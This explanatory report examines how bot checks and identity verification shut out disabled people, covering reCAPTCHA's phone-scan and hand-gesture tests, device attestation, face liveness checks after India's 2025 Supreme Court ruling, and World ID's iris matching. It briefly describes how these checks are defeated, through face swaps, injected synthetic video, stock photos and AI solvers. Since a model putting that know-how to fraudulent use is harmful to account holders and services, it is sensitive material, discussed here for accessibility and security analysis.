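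This remedy may work worst for people who are more severely ill, because their typing varies more from day to day. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Day-to-day variability in naturalistic key-hold duration*, analysed Tappy recordings from 73 patients. The typical day-to-day variation in average hold time was 5.5% among those who called their disease mild and 9.1% among those who called it severe, although only ten people were in the severe group. If a site accepted any day within 11% of a person's usual hold time, and the variation followed a bell curve, the typical mild patient would fail on about 5% of days and the typical severe patient on about 23%. *Modelling and Correcting the Effects of Tremor on Touchscreen Interaction* (2026) cites a four-week study by Montague and colleagues in which the abilities of individual motor-impaired users also differed significantly from session to session.

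The site could allow a wider range for people who vary more, but this would make them easier to imitate, and the width of the range would hint at their health. It could also allow a second attempt, which in an example from Dimaratos and Pöhn cuts the chance of rejecting the account's owner from 2% to 0.04% but raises the chance of accepting an impostor from 1% to 1.99%. If the owner's hands are stiff all day, though, the second attempt will probably fail too, while an impostor still gets an extra chance.

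The browser could analyse the movements on the visitor's device and send the site only a result, not the detailed recordings. However, bot operators control their own browsers and could send a favourable result without moving a pointer. Device attestation could make this harder, but it would exclude some older devices. The result should also be a plain yes or no rather than a detailed score, because even a single number, such as the neuroQWERTY index, can carry health information.

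Sites could also delete the raw data soon after scoring a visit. This limits what a thief or a later owner of the company could learn, but visitors can't easily check that the site has deleted it. Deletion also leaves the operator with less data for reviewing a complaint, retraining the detector or measuring its false positive rate among disabled people.

Recording less detail may be a better compromise. Three of the agents described earlier left average gaps of less than 10 milliseconds between keys, compared with 120 for the students. A site could record only whether most gaps were shorter than 20 milliseconds, which would reveal very little about anyone's hold times. This check would miss an agent that slowed its typing to a human pace, and it might still flag people who use some dictation software.

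The last remedy goes further than treating missing pointer data as a lack of evidence. It would let behaviour of any kind raise the odds that a visitor is human, but never lower them. A detector normally multiplies those odds by *L*, the probability of seeing the behaviour from a person divided by the probability of seeing it from a bot. Under this rule, it would multiply them by *L* or 1, whichever is larger. Someone with an unusually shaky pointer would keep the odds they started with, and the site would have to decide using other evidence.

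The rule weakens security because bots with suspicious movements also keep their starting odds, and a bot that imitates people well can still improve them. It can also be hard to follow. Suppose half of 1,000 visits are human, and behaviour clears 95% of the people and none of the bots. The remaining 525 visits include only 25 by people. An operator who sees that 95% of the uncleared visits are automated will be tempted to block them all, which would again count missing evidence against those 25 people.

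## Google's phone scan and hand gesture tests

In 2026, Google began testing two new challenges for visitors its reCAPTCHA service flags as suspicious. In one, the visitor scans a code with a phone, and in the other, they make a gesture in front of a webcam. Neither test is in general use yet, and people who can't complete them can switch to a picture or audio puzzle. Google's documentation gives no failure rates for either test, so the evidence about who will fail comes mostly from the technical requirements.

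### Scanning a code with a phone

The phone scan, reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification, is part of Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which Google launched on 22 April 2026 to tell people, bots and AI agents apart. Existing reCAPTCHA customers automatically became customers of the new service. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) says the scan is meant to involve a human when an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent, and to make automated fraud "economically unviable". Google's *Select challenge types* says picture and audio puzzles sometimes fail to stop advanced bots or click farms, where paid workers solve puzzles in bulk.

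Site owners write rules for when a challenge appears. According to Google's *Configure challenge policies*, a rule can use the visitor's bot score, internet address, network or browser name. Low scores suggest a bot. In one example, the site challenges everyone who scores below 0.5. In another, it challenges users of one version of Chrome who score below 0.5 and users of a later version who score below 0.7. People who get low scores, perhaps because they use Tor or an unusual browser, are therefore the most likely to face the new test.

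Someone browsing on a computer sees a QR code and scans it with their phone. They then press "Confirm verification" and "Done" on an Android phone, or just "Done" on an iPhone. The phone runs the check in its trusted execution environment, a protected area that ordinary apps cannot inspect or alter. People already browsing on a phone see a button instead of the code.

An Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play services, background software that comes with most Android phones, according to Google's help page. For iPhones, the help page lists iOS 15 as the minimum for scanning a code, while Google's *Select challenge types* lists iOS 16, which an iPhone 7 cannot run. The help page also lists iPads with iPadOS 15 or later as compatible. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived copy of the help page from October 2025 that required Play services 25.39.30, so Google had been preparing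 the test for at least six months before announcing it.

Google's *Fraud Defense release notes* list the QR test as a Preview, a stage before general release, from 24 July 2026. A site can use it only after asking Google to put it on an allowlist. Zhen's figure of more than 14 million protected domains covers the whole service, not just the sites that show QR codes. Some people have seen the codes. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Google testing controversial webcam-based reCAPTCHA that asks for a hand scan* wrote that when reCAPTCHA shows a QR code, they reload the page to get the usual pictures of traffic lights.

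### How device attestation works

Device attestation normally begins in the factory. The manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key into a protected part of the device and issues a certificate vouching for that key. A check then works as follows:

1. The site, or a company acting for it, sends the device a new random number.
2. The protected part of the device describes the hardware and software in use, adds the random number, and signs the result with its key.
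3. The site uses the certificate to check the signature, and makes sure that the random number is the one it sent. This prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.
4. The site compares the description with its list of acceptable devices and software.

The owner can't edit the description, because any change would make the signature invalid. But an honest person can still fail at the last step if their phone isn't on the list, even when its description is correct.

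These steps show that a certain kind of device took part, but not that a person did, because a machine could press the button. The security comes from the cost of the devices. If a bot operator buys a used phone for $100 and it passes 100 checks a day for a year, each check costs about 0.3 cents. If Google accepted only two checks a day from each phone, the cost would rise to about 14 cents. A limit that low could also block a family that shares a phone, or a library that lends one to visitors.

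Google's documentation gives little detail about what the phone reports. In *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Doctorow (2026) writes that the phone scan produces an attestation about the Android device. He argues that this will make it much easier for sites and apps to block people who use alternative versions of Android.

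One such version is GrapheneOS, which is designed for privacy and security and comes without Google's software. Its developers write in *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops* that the test currently works with their optional "sandboxed" Google Play, which gives Google's software no more access to the phone than an ordinary app has. Android apps can use another Google service, the Play Integrity API, to check whether a phone runs approved software, and that service rejects GrapheneOS. Presumably, then, the phone scan doesn't require the same approval yet.

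The developers expect Google to add hardware attestation to the phone scan later. They point out that Google is gradually requiring it for the more commonly used level of Play Integrity. Their forecast is plausible, but they compete with Google, and Google has not announced such a change in its documentation for the phone scan.

A stricter test could also fail people who have never tried to avoid Google. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* reports that some low-quality phones shipped with broken hardware attestation, although Play Integrity still accepts them. Their owners would fail the test if Google required hardware attestation without exempting these phones.

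The developers also dispute that Google's approval is strong evidence that a phone is secure, since Play Integrity accepts phones that have had no security updates for ten years. Android has a separate attestation system that can recognise other operating systems, including GrapheneOS, so Google could accept them without giving up attestation. That would help GrapheneOS users, but not people without a smartphone or tablet.

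### Web Environment Integrity and Private Access Tokens

Google had already proposed attestation for the web in 2023 with Web Environment Integrity, which would have told a site which browser, operating system and device a visitor was using. Mozilla objects that visitors would have lost control to both the company that approved their device and the site that decided which software to accept. If sites had kept lists of approved browsers, new browsers would have had almost no chance, and small existing ones such as Pale Moon would probably have struggled too.

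Doctorow also objects that attestation could make the web less accessible. Some people with photosensitive epilepsy, or who have trouble reading low-contrast text, use browser add-ons to reformat pages. With attestation, a site could refuse to serve them until they turned the add-ons off. The scheme's designers argued that apps already send companies this sort of information about a device, so the scheme would only bring the web in line with apps. Google abandoned the proposal after a public outcry.

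Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, disclose much less. The device proves to Apple that it is genuine, and a separate issuer supplies a limited batch of single-use tokens. The site accepts a token in place of a puzzle. It can confirm that the token is valid, but it cannot link the visitor's visits. This privacy depends on Apple and the issuer not pooling their records.

Mozilla praises the unlinkable tokens and says that limiting their number has helped sites control abuse. But it objects that they work only if the manufacturer, rather than the owner, ultimately controls the device. If many sites relied on them, access to the web would depend on buying expensive hardware from a few companies. Mozilla would prefer a system in which many kinds of organisation could vouch for visitors anonymously.

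Apple's tokens have probably shut out few people so far, because a visitor without one can still solve a puzzle. The GrapheneOS developers note that few sites would turn away everyone who doesn't own an Apple device. The phone scan could be different because it works with both iPhones and ordinary Android phones, which most smartphone owners have. A shop that required the scan would lose far fewer customers than one that required Apple hardware, and might accept that loss.

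Google is trying to solve a real problem. Mozilla itself says that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than people do, so the puzzles give sites little protection. Zhen says the new service should stay invisible to most users. That may be true, but it doesn't help people who are challenged and don't have a suitable phone or tablet.

### Who cannot complete the phone scan

People without a smartphone or tablet can't complete the scan, even if their computer works perfectly. Neither can people whose only mobile device has a broken camera, or who work in a building that forbids such devices. Owners of iPhones too old to run a recent enough version of iOS will also fail.

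People with Google-free versions of Android have particular trouble with the phone scan, because installing the Google Play services it requires can defeat the purpose of their phones. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* says /e/OS and LineageOS may be affected. One possible workaround is microG, free software that replicates Google Play services. /e/OS includes it, but LineageOS's developers reject it because it has to be identified as Google's software, which can create a security risk. It is unclear whether phones with microG pass the scan. Most phones that Huawei has launched since late 2019 also lack Google Play services.

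In May 2026, Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* reported that a GrapheneOS phone would fail the test by default. This is consistent with the developers' statement, because users have to choose to install the sandboxed version of Google Play. A forum user wrote in *reCAPTCHA update adds mobile verification requiring Google Play Services* that people who try the test without Google's software end up on Google's help page.

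An older copy of Google's help page offered people without a suitable phone no way around the requirement. The later version calls the test experimental and tells people who can't complete it to press a "Visual" or "Audio" button instead. Visitors with an unsuitable phone then have to spend time on a puzzle, but they are refused only if they can't solve it.

A blind person using a computer has to learn from their screen reader that the page shows a QR code, work out roughly where it is, and aim a phone camera at it. Spoken guidance on the phone may help them aim, but part of the code may be off screen, and some blind people keep their display off or don't have one.

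On a phone, the test may be easier for blind people than an audio CAPTCHA. They don't have to scan anything, and pressing a button is much less work than transcribing noisy speech. A screen reader should be able to find the button if Google has labelled it properly. However, no published study appears to have tested either version with blind people.

Google could also make the test much easier on computers by showing the QR code's web address as text. This wouldn't help bots, because any program can decode a QR code. A blind or deafblind person could send the address to their phone and open it there. Google's help page already includes a button for iPhone users who have typed in the address by hand.

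### Showing a hand to a webcam

Reports of the hand gesture test appeared in June 2026, including Help Net Security's *Forget traffic lights, Google's reCAPTCHA may ask for hand gestures*. The browser asks for permission to use the camera, and the visitor waves or holds up an open palm. According to Google's *Hand gesture verification*, Google analyses one or more videos and extracts the coordinates of 21 points on the hand. Tom's Hardware reports that Google's MediaPipe hand-tracking software uses the same points. MediaPipe places one at the wrist and four on each finger and the thumb.

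Google says it deletes the videos after the check, never associates them with the visitor's identity, and never records sound. Privacy Guides' *Google Wants to Scan Your Hand for its reCAPTCHA* (2026) objects that the camera could also capture the visitor's face or private documents, and notes that the documentation doesn't mention processing the video on the visitor's device. McNeal's *Google wants you to prove you're human* (2026) finds it unclear whether Google keeps any data, because on the same page where it promises to delete the videos, Google also says it uses and stores the information it collects under its general privacy policy.

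The early version was also easy to fool. Tom's Hardware reports that testers passed it within days using a stock photo. Google may have improved the test since then, but an operator who used that version would have gained very little security by asking visitors for camera access.

Tom's Hardware describes the hand gesture test as limited and optional, and says Google has not announced whether it will release the test generally. *Select challenge types* lists only picture, audio and QR challenges, and Google's release notes up to 25 August 2026 don't mention hand gestures. The test therefore seems rarer than the phone scan, though no count exists of the sites using either.

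Some people can't make the required gesture, for instance because they have no hands, or because paralysis or arthritis prevents them from opening a palm. Someone with a missing finger can wave, but their hand lacks four of the 21 points. The software might guess where those points would be, or fail to recognise the hand at all. A strong tremor could blur the video or move the hand out of the picture. But the shaking also shows that the hand isn't a still photograph, so a well-designed test could count it in the person's favour.

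Most blind people can wave without difficulty, but they can't see whether their hand is in the picture or whether the room is bright enough. Spoken instructions such as "move your hand to the left" could solve much of this problem, but they would not help someone whose computer has no camera.

### What the puzzle fallback is worth

Google says people with accessibility needs who can't use hand gestures will still get picture and audio puzzles. McNeal reports that reCAPTCHA also returns to these puzzles when someone tries the gesture and fails.

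Selecting squares in a grid may be a good alternative for a sighted person with a limb difference, if they have a reliable way to do it. A person with tremor may find it harder because it requires several accurate clicks, although the squares are fairly large.

The fallback helps blind people much less. In the tests by Ding and colleagues described earlier, Google's audio puzzle was harder for people than for the best AI set-up. A deafblind person can use neither kind of puzzle. If they also can't scan the code or make the gesture, Google's documentation lists no other option, although Google says there that it is developing more accessible alternatives.

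The fallback also limits how much security the new tests can add. A bot can decline to scan a code or show a hand and solve a picture or audio puzzle instead. If the puzzles are equally easy to get, the new test stops only bots that can't solve them or don't ask for them. Operators who notice this may want Google to remove the puzzles or make them harder, which would stop more bots but also shut out people who depend on the fallback.

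Sites can at least make the audio easier for blind visitors by choosing the medium difficulty setting instead of hard. *Select challenge types* describes three settings. With the medium setting, visitors get a medium picture puzzle, but those who switch to audio get the easiest level of clip. The hard setting makes both the picture puzzle and the clip hard.

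## Face liveness checks and the 2025 ruling of India's Supreme Court

Banks, phone companies and government agencies often verify new customers by comparing a selfie with an identity document. They add a liveness check to stop fraudsters from holding up a photo of the document's owner. Some real people fail the check, for instance because they can't blink or see where to point the camera. In April 2025, India's Supreme Court ordered regulators to provide alternatives. Nineteen months later, it threatened the government with contempt because blind people still could not complete a widely used face check alone.

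### How a liveness check works

The software first finds a face in the camera image, usually by locating points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It then looks for evidence that a living person is in front of the camera. In an active check, the customer blinks, turns their head or reads out a code. Software can detect a blink by measuring the gap between the eyelids and waiting for it to close and reopen. In a passive check, the customer only has to face the camera, and a classifier examines details such as skin texture, reflections and depth.

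Comparing the selfie with the document is a separate step from the liveness check. *Face Verification, Liveness, and Presentation-Attack Detection* explains that a system that only compared faces would accept a printout of the victim's face.

Some checks require the customer to move the phone rather than their face. FaceTec, which sells liveness software, has users fit their face into an oval on the screen and bring the phone closer during a two-second video. As the phone approaches, a real person's nose grows faster in the picture than their ears, while a flat photo grows evenly. Other checks flash a sequence of colours on the screen, so that an old recording would show the wrong reflections.

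A blink test stops a printed photo, and asking for a random movement stops most recordings. Neither does much against a live face swap, in which software puts the victim's face over the fraudster's and copies the fraudster's blinks. A fraudster can also feed synthetic video into the app in place of the camera picture. iProov's *Facial Biometric Verification* describes a surge in such attacks on remote identity checks, including video calls. iProov sells a defence against them, but the trend is plausible given how much AI video has improved.

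Operators can respond by requiring more complicated movements, but more people will be unable to make them. They can also check that the picture comes from a real camera. This check doesn't depend on the customer's face, but it may require device attestation, which some older phones lack. A blink test alone is a poor compromise because it rejects customers who can't blink and can still accept a good face swap.

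### Three ways to fail

A customer may see the same error message after three quite different failures.

| Failure | Who might be affected | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The software finds no usable face | A blind person who can't centre the picture, or someone with an unusual jaw or nose | Spoken guidance, and training on more varied faces |
| The software finds a face but does not accept that a live person is present | Someone who can't blink or whose face is partly paralysed | Different evidence of liveness |
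| The software accepts the person as live but not as the document's owner | Someone whose face has changed through surgery or illness | A newer photo or another form of identification |

Only a refusal at the liveness step clearly treats the customer as a fake, but a refusal at any of the three steps can shut people out. Fixing one step may not help people who fail at another. For example, replacing the blink with a head turn won't help someone whose face the software never finds.

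Face Equality International's *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* reports cases that resemble all three. In 2024, the organisation surveyed 60 people with conditions such as burns, birthmarks and facial paralysis. One couldn't set up face unlocking because the phone kept prompting them to lift their chin, apparently because of their small jaw. Another couldn't open a bank account because an app "would not approve that I was human". A telehealth company's software failed to match a third person with their ID photo, and they gave up after finding nobody to help. Someone with a job offer couldn't complete the required background check because identity apps did not accept their face as real.

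Among respondents who had tried face recognition in banking or similar secure apps, 14% said it never worked, 33% said it worked only occasionally or sometimes, and 21% said it always worked. These figures are not error rates for the public, because the respondents were volunteers, there was no comparison group, and some couldn't tell whether their face or an ordinary fault had caused the problem. People whose condition changed how their face moved seemed to have more trouble. Liveness checks might be the reason, but the organisation considers its data insufficient to show this.

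### What the tests measured

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) is the best public test, and it covers the whole verification process. It reports results from 3,991 people in the United States, who photographed themselves and their identity cards with their own phones. Each person tried five commercial systems, which the study refers to by animal names. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine people whom a system refused at any step, so it includes refusals caused by blurry documents and failed matches as well as liveness errors.

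To compare groups, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from their participants and measured how much each group's rate varied by chance. They called a system inequitable if any group's rate differed from the average by more than the resulting margin.

| System | False rejection rate | Margin, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
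| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

The finding of "none" is less reassuring than it sounds, because Badger could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another and still counted as equitable. Three other systems also came close to the upper limit for people with the darkest skin. No age group fell outside the margins, but everyone over 50 was in a single group, so a problem specific to people in their eighties could easily have gone unnoticed.

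The rates may be too low because the researchers excluded people who dropped out. They may also be higher than in everyday use, since participants never learned whether they had passed and had no reason to try again with better lighting.

The study did not measure disability. Face Equality International cites an estimate that 72 million people worldwide, roughly 0.9% of the population, have a facial difference. At that share, only about 35 people with a facial difference would have taken part in the study. If a system rejected 30% of them, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

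Fatima and colleagues don't separate liveness errors from other errors. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which ran the study, planned to find out which step caused the most false rejections, according to GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that in a Department of Homeland Security test of liveness checks alone, software from Idemia stopped every attempted attack and remained accurate across demographic groups. Most other products had weaknesses that could affect security and access.

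The vendor OCR Labs announced that its software made no errors in a laboratory test, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric liveness detection from OCR Labs shows no bias in BixeLab testing*. The test covered men, women and transgender people aged 18 to 70 from eight ethnic groups, so it left out pensioners over 70, who in India may have to prove every year that they are alive. No published test appears to give liveness or face detection error rates for people with facial differences, blind people or people who can't control their head movements.

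### Pragya Prasun and Amar Jain

In July 2023, Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to a branch of ICICI Bank to open an account. NDTV's *How Acid Attack Survivor's KYC Struggle Led To Top Court's Landmark Verdict* reports that staff insisted she blink for a "live photograph", which her injuries made impossible. The staff could already see that she was alive, so they didn't need a blink to confirm it. According to her petition, as reported in Moneylife's *Supreme Court Issues 20 Directions to Ease KYC for Visually Impaired*, the bank made an exception only after an uproar on social media.

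Prasun and other acid attack survivors petitioned the Supreme Court about the "know your customer" (KYC) checks that people in India need to pass for bank accounts, SIM cards, pensions and insurance. Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, brought a second petition about the same checks. The court decided both cases on 30 April 2025 in Justice Mahadevan's judgment, *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors* (2025).

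Jain had difficulty with more than blinking. Companies required customers to read a random code from the screen, centre their face without spoken guidance, or enter a passcode within 30 seconds. Many blind people sign with a thumbprint, but digital KYC providers did not accept a picture of one. Rules also limited the help customers could get. One set barred anyone else from appearing in the live photograph, and the petitioners said that the central bank's rules also prohibited prompting.

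The regulators replied that they had never made blinking compulsory. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, said officials on a video call could ask varied questions instead. The securities regulator mentioned nodding, facial expressions and holding up a passcode. But the rules required proof of "liveness" without defining it, and many companies had chosen to test for a blink. The telecommunications department had ended paper checks from January 2024, then restored them for disabled customers that March after Prasun complained.

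The court based its decision on Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. It reasoned that people increasingly need digital systems to get essential services, so exclusion from those systems can deny them a life of dignity and equal participation. It concluded that Article 21, read together with the constitution's guarantees of equality, requires the state to make digital services accessible. The court also relied on India's 2016 disability law, which requires "reasonable accommodation", meaning adjustments that don't impose a disproportionate or undue burden.

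The regulators did not oppose the petitioners' aims, so the court never had to decide how much extra fraud would amount to an undue burden. As a result, the judgment is a strong statement of the right but gives little guidance in disputes over security.

The court issued twenty directions. The Reserve Bank had to tell companies to adopt ways of proving liveness other than blinking. It also had to clarify that companies could use video calls. Companies had to accept thumbprints, undergo regular accessibility audits, and include blind people when testing new apps and features. The authorities had to keep paper-based checks available, set up helplines, and give a designated officer the power to override automated rejections.

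These directions cover all three kinds of failure, since an officer can approve someone whose face the software couldn't find, accept as live or match. But the testing requirement names only blind people, not people with facial differences. None of the directions requires companies to publish rejection rates or sets a time limit for human review. The directions also leave the ban on prompting in place, although the helplines are supposed to offer step-by-step assistance.

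### What changed after the ruling

The Reserve Bank of India (2025) amended its rules on 14 August 2025 to say that a liveness check on a video call "shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs". Companies also may not reject an application "without application of mind", an Indian legal phrase meaning that nobody actually considered the case, and the officer handling it must record the reasons for a rejection. If officers noted which of the three failures had occurred, these records could supply the missing error rates.

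The amendment does not name any alternative to blinking or mention prompting. It also lists face authentication through Aadhaar, India's national identity system, as an accepted way to verify a customer. According to Jain's latest application to the court, many blind people still couldn't use this method without help by November 2026. *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* (Mohanty, 2026) reports that on 16 November the court demanded a detailed response and a fixed timeline. Jain said that no workable solution was in place and that blind people lost their privacy when they had to rely on others.

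Other disputes have followed. Bakshi (2026), in *NEET-UG*, reported that the court would hear a disabled medical school applicant's plea for alternative identity checks that September. There appears to be no public count of how many Indian banks have replaced their blink tests or how many disabled customers they still reject.

Banks are also under pressure to become stricter. In October 2026, the Supreme Court said that they should compensate fraud victims when poor checks were to blame, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Calls for Banks to Compensate Digital Fraud Victims for Losses* (2026). The case concerned "digital arrest" scams, in which callers pose as police and frighten people into transferring money. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026) reports 21,928 complaints in the first eight months of the year, with more than ₹647 crore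 (6.47 billion rupees) involved, or about 295,000 rupees per complaint. The Reserve Bank was expected to issue revised KYC rules by 30 November. If banks must pay for fraudulent accounts they carelessly open, but not for wrongly refusing customers, they will tend to refuse more people.

### Whom human review helps

Human review can help anyone whose difficulty is obvious to another person, such as a customer with scarred eyelids. It works only if the reviewer has authority to overrule the software, which staff at Prasun's branch evidently lacked or did not use. Reviewers may also defer to the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful US arrests by March 2026 linked to mistaken face matches and calls such errors "as much human as machine".

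Blind customers need a reviewer who can guide them. The Reserve Bank could let officers say "move the phone to the left" while still forbidding anyone to supply answers to security questions. Some people with facial differences may dislike the review itself. One respondent to Face Equality International's survey dreaded airport gates because a failure meant dealing with an officer who would probably comment on their face.

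There appear to be no published figures on how long these reviews take in India, but an invented example shows the work and risk involved. A bank receives applications from 10,000 genuine customers and 100 fraudsters. Its software wrongly rejects 10.5% of the customers, the best rate in the American test, and catches 95 fraudsters. Reviewing all 1,145 rejections at ten minutes each takes about 190 hours, or 27 seven-hour working days. If reviewers approve 95% of the rejected customers and 10% of the rejected fraudsters, about 1,000 more genuine customers get accounts, but fraudulent accounts rise from 5 to about 15.

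Fraudsters make up 1% of the applicants but 8% of the people in the review queue, so reviewers need better evidence than a second look at the same video. A video call may not be enough, since face swaps work there too. Meeting in person rules out a face swap, but the customer may have to travel far, and app-only companies may have no office nearby. A bank could open an account with a low transfer limit straight away and raise the limit after a visit or a check of other documents. The customer could then receive wages while waiting, and a fraudster who got through could move only a little money.

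## Iris and fingerprint enrolment: World ID and Aadhaar

A bank's face check compares a customer with the photo on one document. World ID, a form of proof of personhood, compares each newcomer's eyes with those of everyone already enrolled, so that nobody can enrol twice. It should wrongly reject very few people as duplicates, according to World's own figures. The camera probably fails to capture the irises of far more people, though there appears to be no count of them. The best evidence of what happens when a biometric system refuses real people comes from Aadhaar, India's identity system, although it tests something different.

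### From a photograph to a credential

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded World. Its parent company, Tools for Humanity, built the project around the Orb, a spherical camera that photographs a person's face and irises. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter from World's whitepaper, explains how the software turns the pictures into a code and compares it with others:

1. The Orb takes infrared pictures of both eyes. The software accepts only sharp pictures in which the eye is wide open, looks into the camera and shows enough of the iris.
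2. A neural network labels each pixel as pupil, iris, white of the eye, eyelash and so on.
3. The software unrolls the ring of the iris into a rectangle. This evens out differences in distance, pupil size and head tilt.
4. At each point of a grid, filters look for lines and edges and record the result as two bits. Together these bits form the iris code, which has more than 10,000 of them.
5. The system compares the new code with all the earlier ones by calculating the Hamming distance, the share of visible bits that differ. Two pictures of the same eye usually have a distance below 0.3. Different eyes average about 0.45, after the software has tried several rotations to find the closest fit.

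If no earlier iris code is close enough, the person receives a World ID, and their phone holds the secret key for it. According to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, World says the Orb encrypts the pictures, sends them to the phone and deletes its own copies. Several organisations hold the encrypted iris code and work together to compare it with earlier ones, and World says none of them can read it.

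Apps never receive the iris code. When an app requests verification, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that it holds a valid World ID, without revealing which one. ForkLog reports that the 2026 version adds one-time "nullifiers", codes meant to strengthen this anonymity. In general, a nullifier lets an app detect repeat use of a credential without identifying its holder.

### Eyes the Orb can't capture

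Some people may fail the quality test, which comes before any comparison to find duplicates. Nystagmus, an involuntary movement of the eyes, could blur the picture or turn the eye away from the camera. People with aniridia have little or no iris to photograph. Drooping eyelids, a scarred cornea or an artificial eye could also cause a failure. Some blind people have healthy irises but can't tell where to look, a problem that spoken instructions might solve. These are inferences from what the software requires, because World's chapter gives no failure rate for any of these conditions.

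World tested its matching software on pictures of 303 people, some of whom had an "eye disease or defects", but the chapter doesn't list the conditions or the number of people with each. The test also measured only how well the software matched pictures, so it doesn't cover people who can't supply a usable one. If one person in 1,000 had irises that the Orb couldn't capture, a random group of 303 people would have about a 74% chance of including no such person.

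World counts a newcomer as a duplicate only if both irises match those of the same earlier person. If a newcomer has only one usable eye, World would have to refuse them or rely on a much less certain comparison. The chapter has no rule for this case.

### The arithmetic of duplicates

Suppose *N* people have enrolled, and any two different people have a probability *f* of matching by accident. If the comparisons are independent, the system wrongly rejects a newcomer with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. If *f* is one in a billion, it would wrongly reject 2% of newcomers once 20 million people had enrolled, and 63% once a billion had.

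Biometric engineers call *f* the false match rate. A false match on a phone lock lets a stranger in, but at an Orb it keeps a newcomer from enrolling, while a missed match lets someone enrol twice. Some warnings about biometrics therefore apply to World in reverse. Forrester suggests that alcohol might cause wrongful rejections by dilating the pupil. That could happen with a phone lock, but at an Orb a dilated pupil would, if anything, make someone who had already enrolled look like a newcomer.

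World lowers the false match rate mainly by using both eyes. Let *f* now be the false match rate for one eye, and *q* the probability that the software misses an eye it has seen before. If a match on either eye counts, the false match rate roughly doubles, to 1 − (1 − *f*)². If both eyes have to match, it drops to *f*², but the chance of missing a repeat enrolment rises to 1 − (1 − *q*)², or about 2*q*. These formulas assume that errors in the two eyes are independent.

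World's chapter includes three sets of error rates. One comes from John Daugman, who invented the iris code, and another from an algorithm by the Japanese company NEC that a US government institute tested. The third is World's own cautious estimate from early in the project. The last three columns of the table follow from the formulas.

| Error rates | *f*, one eye | *q*, one eye | Newcomers rejected at 18 million enrolled, either eye counts | Newcomers rejected at 1 billion enrolled, both eyes must match | Repeat enrolments missed, both eyes must match |
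|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman | 1.1 in 10 million | 0.014% | 98% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| NEC | 1 in 100 million | 4.5% | 30% | 0.00001% | 8.8% |
| World's early estimate | 1 in 1 million | 0.5% | Nearly 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If a match on either eye were enough to reject someone, the system would wrongly reject too many people to work at World's present size. Requiring both eyes to match makes wrongful rejection rare even at a billion people, though with NEC's error rates about one in eleven attempts to enrol again would succeed. World says its own software roughly matches Daugman's figures.

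### How far to trust one in 40 trillion

World puts its false match rate at 1 in 40 trillion. At that rate, a new applicant would have a 1 in 2.2 million chance of being wrongly rejected with 18 million people enrolled, and a 1 in 40,000 chance with a billion enrolled. If *f* is the false match rate and *N* is the number of people enrolled, the expected total of wrongful rejections is roughly *fN*²/2. That is about four people by the time 18 million have enrolled, 12,500 by a billion and 800,000 by eight billion.

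A sample of 303 people is too small to measure a rate that low. The software classified all 2.5 million pairs of pictures correctly, but a false match rate of about one in a million could still have produced that result even if the pairs were independent. They weren't independent, because 303 people can be paired in only 45,753 ways.

The figure evidently comes from a calculation instead. World estimates that pictures of two different eyes have a 1.6 in 10 million chance of a distance below 0.38. Squaring that gives 1 in 39 trillion, so World seems to have assumed that errors for the two eyes are independent. That assumption is reasonable for the iris patterns themselves, since a person's left and right irises are about as different as those of two strangers.

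It is less safe for poor pictures. Someone with drooping eyelids shows less iris in both eyes, which leaves fewer bits to compare in each. Chance agreement is then more likely in both, just as 70% heads comes up fairly often in ten coin tosses but almost never in a thousand. World can guard against this by requiring more of the iris to be visible, but then the Orb's capture will fail for more people. Some of the improvement in *f* may therefore come from refusing people earlier, at a step that the published error rates don't include.

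Daugman's *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* is better evidence that different irises rarely match. It used 632,500 iris images from border control in the Middle East, taken from people of 152 nationalities. With reasonable thresholds, the false match rate was below 1 in 200 billion. At that rate, a newcomer compared with a billion people would be wrongly rejected less than 0.5% of the time. But the database held only eyes that the border cameras had managed to photograph.

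Capture failures probably matter much more than false duplicates. If the Orb failed to capture one person in 1,000 (an invented rate), it would have turned away about 18,000 people by the time 18 million had enrolled, compared with about four turned away as duplicates. At that rate, the true *f* would have to be thousands of times World's figure for false duplicates to be as common.

False duplicates would also be easier to correct. Two pictures of the same eye taken weeks apart typically differ in about 20% of their bits. If a newcomer's first scan differs from a stranger's code in 37% of bits, and the changes in a second scan are spread at random, the expected difference rises to about 42%, safely above the 38% cut-off. Someone who really had enrolled before would stay near 20%. A second scan should therefore clear most people whom the first one wrongly rejected, though it would do little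 for someone with aniridia.

### Losing the phone

A person can also enrol and then lose the phone that holds the key. If they try to enrol again at an Orb, an accurate check will recognise their irises and refuse them. The refusal is correct because they already have a World ID, but they can't use it.

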